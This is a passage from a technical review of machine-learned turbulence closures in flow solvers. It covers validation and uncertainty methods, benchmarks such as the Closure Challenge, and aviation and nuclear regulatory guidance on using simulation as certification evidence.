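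The baseline needs its own error estimate. Outside the marked region, the ensemble of Buchanan and colleagues varies only because changes inside the region affect the surrounding flow. On the curved step, the two-sigma intervals for $k$ contained 64% of the LES values in the corrected cells but only 2% over the whole flow. For velocity, the figures were 56% and 11%. Some misses may be tiny errors where the spread is almost zero, but the intervals clearly leave out SST's errors.

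Local caution also does not limit errors that arrive from upstream. On a flat plate, the momentum thickness $\theta$, which measures how much momentum the boundary layer has lost, grows as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dx}=\frac{c_f}{2},$$

where $c_f$ is the skin-friction coefficient. If the learned closure overestimates friction by 10% along the whole plate, $\theta$ is 10% too large at the end. If the switch then selects the baseline, even a perfect baseline starts with the wrong boundary layer and may predict separation too early. In subsonic flow, the resulting pressure changes also affect the flow upstream.

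An engineer can check for this by computing the drag three times, with the baseline everywhere, with the learned closure everywhere and with the switch in place. Large differences between the results show that the choice of model matters. Small differences are only mildly reassuring, because the models may share an error.

### What a fair test of generality requires

A fair test withholds whole types of flow. Testing on random cells from the training flows is too easy, as the forest's $R^2$ of 0.99 shows, and a new hill shape is only modestly different from other hills. No setting should be tuned on the withheld flows either. Buchanan and colleagues never trained their networks on the hump, and in the main study they also excluded the curved step from training, but earlier work had tuned the classifier's thresholds on both flows.

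The closure also has to run in the solver, and the test should include simple attached flows such as a flat plate and a channel. Testing the blend only on the hump would have missed its errors on the plate.

A learned closure should be compared with a standard model tuned equally carefully. The jet expert of Oulghelou and colleagues, for instance, amounts to changing one constant, so a more complex learned jet closure should have to beat a standard model with that constant refitted to the same data.

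NASA's 2022 symposium promoted such tests with a "Collaborative Testing Challenge" for data-driven RANS models, one of the two themes listed in *NASA Langley 2022 Symposium on Turbulence Modeling* (Rumsey, 2022). The flat plate, hump and airfoil cases above come from that challenge. At the symposium, Spalart (2022), in *An Old-Fashioned Framework for Machine Learning in Turbulence Modeling*, complained that nothing from about five years of papers had appeared in NASA's Turbulence Modeling Resource, a public collection of models and test cases, and that what the papers produced was often "not a model".

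*The Closure Challenge*, the shared benchmark of McConkey and colleagues, meets some of these requirements. These were the standings in March 2026:

| Entry | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reissmann, Fang and Sandberg | 0.0595 |
| Wu and Zhang, conditioned field inversion | 0.0624 |
| Montoya, Oulghelou and Cinnella, blended experts | 0.0779 |

The third entry used an existing model without adapting it to the challenge data, so its lower rank doesn't show that blending is the weaker method. Entrants choose their own training data, so the score reflects the data as well as the method. They may also train on other periodic hills, in which case that type of flow is not new to their models.

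The benchmark has no flat-plate case, and its leaderboard has no score for SST, although the organisers supply the SST solutions needed to compute one. Because the vortices in ducts are weak, leaving them out of all three duct cases would directly add at most about 0.004 to the score, which is close to the 0.003 gap between the top two entries. The score also does not reward a well-calibrated interval.

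The first leaderboard covers only two-dimensional computations. McConkey and colleagues also provide data for a wing–body junction, a simplified car and a three-dimensional hill, and plan a separate leaderboard for such flows. ML4Fluids' *Data-Driven Turbulence Modelling Challenge*, which builds on NASA's challenge, is also aimed at three-dimensional industrial cases. Entries are judged on accuracy, generality and the amount of computation required. For LES, APRIORI's *Machine Learning for Fluids, Amsterdam 2026* describes the CYPHER Data Challenge, a shared benchmark for learned closures in turbulent hydrogen flames.

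## What aviation and nuclear regulators ask of simulation evidence

Benchmarks such as *The Closure Challenge* rank closures against one another, whereas a regulator has to decide whether a particular prediction is accurate enough to show that an aircraft or a nuclear component is safe. Aviation and nuclear regulators have general requirements for simulation evidence and are developing guidance on machine learning, but they have so far said little about how the two apply together to a learned closure inside a flow solver.

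### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, for example by comparing the computed flow over a flat plate with an exact solution. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run, much of which comes from the finite grid. Validation compares the results with experiments to test how well the equations, including the closure, describe the real flow.

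A common way to estimate grid error is Richardson extrapolation, according to Schaefer, Romero and colleagues, in *Approaches for Quantifying Uncertainties in Computational Modeling for Aerospace Applications*. Suppose that the peak wall temperature in a test rig comes out as 708, 660 and 648 K on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before. (These numbers are invented.) The change shrinks from 48 to 12 K, a factor of $2^2$, so the error left on the finest grid is about

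$$\frac{660-648}{2^2-1}=4\ \text{K}.$$

This works only if the changes shrink regularly. A learned closure whose output jumps between neighboring cells may break that pattern.

The standard V&V 20, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), separates the numerical error from the error of the model. Let $S$ be the simulated value and $D$ the measured one. Their difference is

$$E=S-D=\delta_{\text{model}}+\delta_{\text{num}}+\delta_{\text{input}}-\delta_D,$$

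where the last three terms are the errors in the numerical solution, in inputs such as material properties, and in the measurement. Nobody knows these three errors exactly, only roughly how large they may be. If they are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty,

$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_D^2},\qquad \delta_{\text{model}}\in[E-u_{\text{val}},\;E+u_{\text{val}}].$$

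Suppose the measured temperature in the rig is 640 K, so $E=8$ K, and the three uncertainties are 4, 12 and 3 K. Then $u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{16+144+9}=13$ K, and the model error lies between −5 and +21 K. The simulation agrees with the experiment to within $u_{\text{val}}$, but the test doesn't show whether the model's prediction is too high or too low. If better measurements of the inputs made $u_{\text{input}}$ negligible and $E$ stayed at 8 K, $u_{\text{val}}$ would fall to 5 K. The model error would then lie between 3 and 13 K, so the model's prediction would be too high.

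The same reasoning applies when an engineer compares closures, because the closure that lands nearer the measurement can have the larger model error. Suppose SST gives 655 K in this rig, 15 K above the measurement, and the learned closure gives 648 K, 8 K above it. Both runs use the same uncertain inputs. If the errors other than the model's add up to +13 K, the model error is +2 K for SST and −5 K for the learned closure, so SST is the more accurate model. A closure trained on this rig's data could learn to cancel the input error in this way.

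An applicant who uses a learned closure must also decide how to classify the network's weights. If the weights are treated as uncertain inputs, a wider spread of weights increases $u_{\text{val}}$ and makes it easier to "agree" with the experiment. Treating the trained network as a fixed part of the model avoids this, because its error then counts toward $\delta_{\text{model}}$.

### Inside and outside the validated domain

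A successful validation applies to the conditions tested. *Rotorcraft Flight Simulation to Support Aircraft Certification*, by Rylko, van't Hoff and colleagues, describes a European project on helicopter certification that defines the domain of validation as the convex set of all tested conditions, so any condition between tested ones counts as interpolation. Predictions outside this set belong to the domain of extrapolation, where the applicant has to estimate how much the uncertainty grows.

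A point inside the validation domain can still be far from any test, as with the convex hull of a closure's training data. An airfoil validated at 5° and 20°, for example, may stall in between. Heinrich, in *Verification & validation of CFD and fluid-structure-interaction simulation for digital certification*, gives a related example from Boeing's German subsidiary. With SST, the computed lift of a NACA 4412 airfoil matched experiments at moderate angles, but the simulated airfoil stalled at too high an angle. Heinrich accepts this error because the intended use is a wing at moderate angles. The suspected causes are a coarse mesh and an inflow turbulence level of 5% instead of 0.1%, so the closure may not be the cause.

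A flight condition between two validated ones can also give a learned closure local inputs far from its training data. Rylko and colleagues recommend setting limits on the inputs, outputs and internal states of each component of a simulation and checking whether a run exceeds them. One such limit could be the region covered by the training data, although this check would miss cases where familiar inputs need a different stress from the one in the training data.

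To judge whether a prediction is good enough, they compare the margin $M$ between the prediction and the permitted limit with the uncertainty $U$:

$$CR=\frac{M}{U}.$$

If the temperature limit in the example is 680 K, the margin is 32 K and this confidence ratio is $32/13\approx2.5$. If extrapolation to another design raises $U$ to 30 K, the ratio falls to 1.07. Rylko and colleagues suggest minimum ratios from 1.0 to 1.4, with higher values for more extrapolation and for decisions that rely more on the simulation. They call these numbers purely notional.

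The ratio is reliable only if $U$ is accurate. Eidi and colleagues tested a Bayesian closure on new geometries, and its errors were about 2.9 times the stated standard deviation. If $U$ is too small by that factor, a calculated ratio of 1.4 should be 0.48.

Rylko and colleagues also advise against extrapolating with phenomenological submodels, which reproduce data without deriving the behavior from physical laws, because there is no robust way to assess their error. A neural-network closure might be one of these, although it works inside the equations for conservation of mass and momentum, and SST also has constants fitted to data. An applicant would probably have to argue the classification with the regulator.

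### Replacing flight tests with analysis

Certification by analysis means supplementing flight tests with engineering computations to show that an aircraft meets the rules. *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues, 2024) says the computations must be accurate enough to give the same level of safety as a flight test.

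Aviation rules already allow some use of simulation as evidence. For helicopters, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept either tests or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". FAA guidance counts flight simulation as a calculation, but the hard part is demonstrating that it is as accurate as testing. For large airplanes, the FAA's Advisory Circular 25-7D describes when simulation may replace a flight test.

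Regulators have accepted CFD for at least one narrow purpose. A large antenna or radar housing on the fuselage can disturb the airflow and cause vibration. Schaefer, Romero and colleagues report that EASA and the FAA let applicants use CFD to show that the vibration is not excessive, provided they show that the tool is valid for its intended use and that the modeling errors are understood. Regulators have accepted this use of CFD in many certification projects.

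For broader use, AIAA's *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021) recommends six tasks. AIAA is a professional society for aerospace engineers, and Schaefer, Romero and colleagues list the tasks as follows:

1. Manage the configuration and the process.
2. Verify the models.
3. Verify that the analysts applied them correctly.
4. Validate the models.
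5. Justify that the analysis is adequate despite possible errors and uncertainty.
6. Summarize whether it is applicable for showing compliance.

More recent documents don't settle how to validate CFD for this purpose. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) is mainly for new kinds of aircraft such as air taxis, but applicants may use it for others. EASA has drafted a memorandum on simulation in structural certification. Heinrich found no equivalent guidance for validating CFD in steps, from simple test cases to a complete wing, and therefore proposes a sequence of steps.

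Progress is likely to be gradual. Juan Alonso, an author of a NASA-sponsored guide to certification by analysis, told Aerospace America that for many required scenarios the predictions are not accurate enough to replace flight tests and the margin of error is unknown. The 2024 position paper, whose authors work at Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, forecasts wider use between 2040 and 2050 if several gaps close, including the lack of benchmark data and of established methods for quantifying uncertainty.

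A modified version of a certified aircraft is an easier case. *Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty for Modified Aircraft Configurations* (Denham, Patil and colleagues, 2022) combines flight tests or other accurate data for the original with CFD or wind-tunnel data for both versions. It uses knowledge of the original to estimate the model error for the modified aircraft. The estimate is still an extrapolation, though usually a short one.

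### A simulated roll test

In *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases*, Mukhopadhaya (2022) propagated turbulence-model uncertainty through to a certification requirement. The FAA requires an airliner with one engine out to roll from a 30° bank on one side to 30° on the other within 11 seconds. The study used a generic design similar to the Bombardier CRJ700 regional jet.

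The aerodynamic data came from three sources. AVL, a fast program that ignores viscosity, supplied thousands of values. SU2 supplied RANS results with the SST model from 150 runs, one normal and five with perturbed stresses at each of 25 combinations of angle of attack and sideslip. Wind- and water-tunnel tests supplied the most accurate data. Gaussian processes combined the sources into a database with uncertainties. Mukhopadhaya drew 1,000 slightly different versions of the aircraft from this database and ran each through a flight simulator.

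The simulator prescribed the 11-second roll and calculated the control deflections it would take. For each type of control surface, the success measure was

$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{largest deflection required}}{\text{largest deflection available}},$$

so a negative value means failure. With the aircraft's normal limits, all 1,000 versions passed. To make the comparison informative, Mukhopadhaya reduced the aileron limit from 25° to 15° and the rudder limit from 30° to 20°, and left out the spoilers.

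| Data in the database | Failures from too little aileron | Failures from too little rudder |
|---|---|---|
| AVL | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| AVL and RANS | 15.1% | 37.1% |
| AVL, RANS and tunnel tests | 39.2% | 0% |
| Tunnel tests only | 30.8% | 0% |

These percentages describe uncertainty about one design, which either can or cannot do the maneuver. Adding RANS data lowered the average rudder measure from 0.36 to 0.04, and this shift alone explains nearly all the extra failures. With the tunnel data, the average was 0.08 and the standard deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.02, so the failures disappeared.

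The study shows how to carry the uncertainty through to a pass-or-fail result, but it is a weak test of the turbulence-model estimate. Simulating deflected control surfaces with RANS would have taken too much computation, so the effect of the ailerons and rudder came from AVL and the tunnel tests. The Gaussian processes also treat the range from the perturbed runs as a normal distribution, although that range has no probability attached. In the grid study for this aircraft, the estimated turbulence-model uncertainty was smaller than the discretization error.

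Using only part of the data also produced a confident answer that the full data contradict. When Mukhopadhaya kept the wind tunnel data only for large angles, where AVL and RANS are least reliable, the aileron failure rate rose to 96.4%. AVL was also too inaccurate at smaller angles, and the stated uncertainty was too small to cover the error.

### CFD in nuclear safety reviews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has closely examined the use of CFD for dry casks, which store spent nuclear fuel. The binding rules are in Part 72 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy. NRC guidance suggests keeping the metal cladding around the fuel below 400 °C, and applicants increasingly use CFD to show that their designs do so.

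Zigh and Solis (2013) set out the NRC's advice for these simulations, both RANS and LES, in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Best Practice Guidelines for Dry Cask Applications*. They warn that the turbulence models in commercial codes are not general and that the wrong choice can greatly affect the result, so they compare several models with experiments. Their guidelines build partly on work at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which set up three groups in 2003 to review CFD for reactor safety. One of these groups wrote best-practice guidelines (Smith, Mahaffy and colleagues, *An Overview of Past and Present CFD Activities*).

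Hall, Zigh and Solis (2019) report in *CFD Validation of Vertical Dry Cask Storage System* that applicants usually submit a predicted cladding temperature without calculating its uncertainty. To estimate this uncertainty, they simulated a cask giving off about 30.5 kW of heat at the North Anna power plant. They followed the ASME procedure and varied about 20 inputs. All the measured temperatures fell within the calculated uncertainty bands.

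The validation uncertainty for the peak cladding temperature in this comparison was 63 K, but applicants have asked for approval with margins of 10 to 20 K or less. Even if simulation and measurement had agreed exactly, the model error could have been several times the margin. For margins of 10 to 20 K, the confidence ratio of Rylko and colleagues would be between 0.16 and 0.32. An experiment like this also cannot show that one closure is 10 K more accurate than another.

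Most of the uncertainty came from small, unmeasured gaps inside the cask. Hall and colleagues could not treat the gaps as independent, because the heat passes through several of them on its way out. If two gaps each contribute 20 K of uncertainty, the total is 28 K if the errors are independent but 40 K if they always have the same sign.

They conclude that the cask test was not a "CFD-grade" experiment, which needs enough local measurements, well-defined boundary conditions and known measurement errors. Zigh and Gonzalez (2020) report in *Validation of a Computational Fluid Dynamics Method Using Vertical Dry Cask Simulator* that a purpose-built rig met this standard. The rig held a single fuel assembly with realistic geometry and simulated decay heat. The predicted temperature and air flow agreed with the measurements to within the validation uncertainty, which was low.

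### From test rig to reactor

Zigh and Gonzalez could relate their rig to real casks through dimensional analysis, which compares the ratios of the forces in two flows. Larger systems such as reactors often need a scaled-down rig, and then it may be impossible to match all the ratios at once. For a flow driven partly by buoyancy, two important ones are

$$Re=\frac{UL}{\nu},\qquad Ri=\frac{g\,\alpha_T\,\Delta T\,L}{U^2},$$

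where $L$ is the size, $\Delta T$ the temperature difference, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $\alpha_T$ the thermal expansion coefficient. The Richardson number $Ri$ compares buoyancy with inertia.

A quarter-scale rig with the same fluid and temperature difference as the reactor can match the reactor's $Ri$ or its $Re$, but not both. At half the reactor's velocity, $Ri$ is correct but $Re$ is eight times too low; at four times the reactor's velocity, $Re$ is correct but $Ri$ is 64 times too low. Either way, the reactor lies outside the tested range in one of the two numbers. Tests at several scales can show a trend, but someone still has to extrapolate it to full size.

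This matters more for a learned closure than for SST, because the learned closure may no longer be calibrated to the law of the wall, and inputs such as a Reynolds number based on wall distance may take values absent from its training data. *Toward Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty of Neural Network–Based Turbulence Closures* identifies uncertainty as the main obstacle to using such closures in nuclear engineering.

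### Guidance on machine learning

EASA's main guidance is its concept paper on machine learning. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA sets objectives for data quality, training and testing that applicants can use until formal rules exist. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only applications below the highest levels of criticality. The paper covers aircraft parts and other aviation systems that contain a trained model. Its objectives do not apply directly to a closure that an engineer uses on the ground to design a wing, because the closure is not part of such a system.

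Two newer EASA documents are still proposals. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that this NPA is the first step of a longer rulemaking task. EASA intends to extend the NPA's framework to more areas of aviation later.

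EASA's position on tools is more relevant to a learned closure. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A learned closure that helps choose a wing shape would probably not need qualification if flight tests later confirm the wing's performance, but it probably would if its prediction replaces those tests. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* presents EASA's work plan for 2024 to 2027, which lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate item.

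In the United States, an assessment for the NRC covered more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC concludes that its framework is generally sufficient for AI but needs clarification in some areas. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, which fall into eight categories. A learned closure would probably belong to the category "special computations", which includes calculations for which existing databases could be used to train a model.

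Existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill these gaps, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). The assessment recommended guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, and how to test and document computations. The NRC working group that took up the recommendations prefers flexible guidance for particular uses over new rules.

The nuclear field also has a shared test for learned models, though not for closures. It is a Nuclear Energy Agency benchmark on critical heat flux, the heat flux at which boiling stops cooling a surface effectively. Jean-Marie Le Corre of Westinghouse was to present its first results at an NRC workshop.

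The documents differ greatly in legal weight:

| Status | Aviation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Binding requirements | FAA regulations; EASA certification specifications that apply to a project | Part 72 on spent-fuel storage |
| Regulators' guidance | FAA Advisory Circular 25-7D; EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | 400 °C cladding limit; CFD guidelines by Zigh and Solis |
| Technical standards and recommended practice | ASME V&V 20; documents from AIAA and SAE International | ASME V&V 20; Nuclear Energy Agency guidelines |
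| Drafts and proposals | EASA's structural memorandum, NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 | Machine-learning guidance under discussion at the NRC |
| Research | Confidence ratio of Rylko and colleagues; roll study by Mukhopadhaya | Critical-heat-flux benchmark |

### Evidence for a learned closure

None of these documents gives a specific procedure for validating a learned component inside a flow solver. No approval based on a learned turbulence closure was found in the public EASA, FAA and NRC material described above, but one may exist, because much of the evidence companies submit is confidential.

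The existing requirements suggest what an applicant would have to provide. The middle column below lists what regulators and standards bodies already ask for or recommend, and the last column is inference.

| Evidence | Existing basis | What it would probably mean for a learned closure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | AIAA's task on configuration management; EASA's call for configuration control | Freeze the weights, solver version, output limits and fallback thresholds. Treat a retrained network as a new model. |
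| Training-data record | EASA's questions on how developers chose and labeled the data; the recommendation to the NRC on data quality | List every flow used for training or tuning, with its Reynolds number and source. Keep the validation flows separate. |
| Validated domain | Domains of validation and extrapolation in the rotorcraft work | State the domain both in operating conditions and in the closure's local inputs, and check both in every run. |
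| Tested intervals | ASME V&V 20; AIAA's task on justifying adequacy | Measure coverage for the regulated quantity, such as peak temperature, on types of flow absent from training. |

The intervals will probably be the hardest to supply. Keeping a fixed version and a data record mainly takes discipline, but testing an interval takes several independent experiments with a small validation uncertainty. The North Anna cask temperature measurements would not qualify, although they were extensive and came from a real cask.

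Dennis notes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether the evidence is complete. Early meetings and draft reports have helped in such cases. An applicant with a learned closure could use them to agree with reviewers on the validation flows and the required coverage before running the tests.
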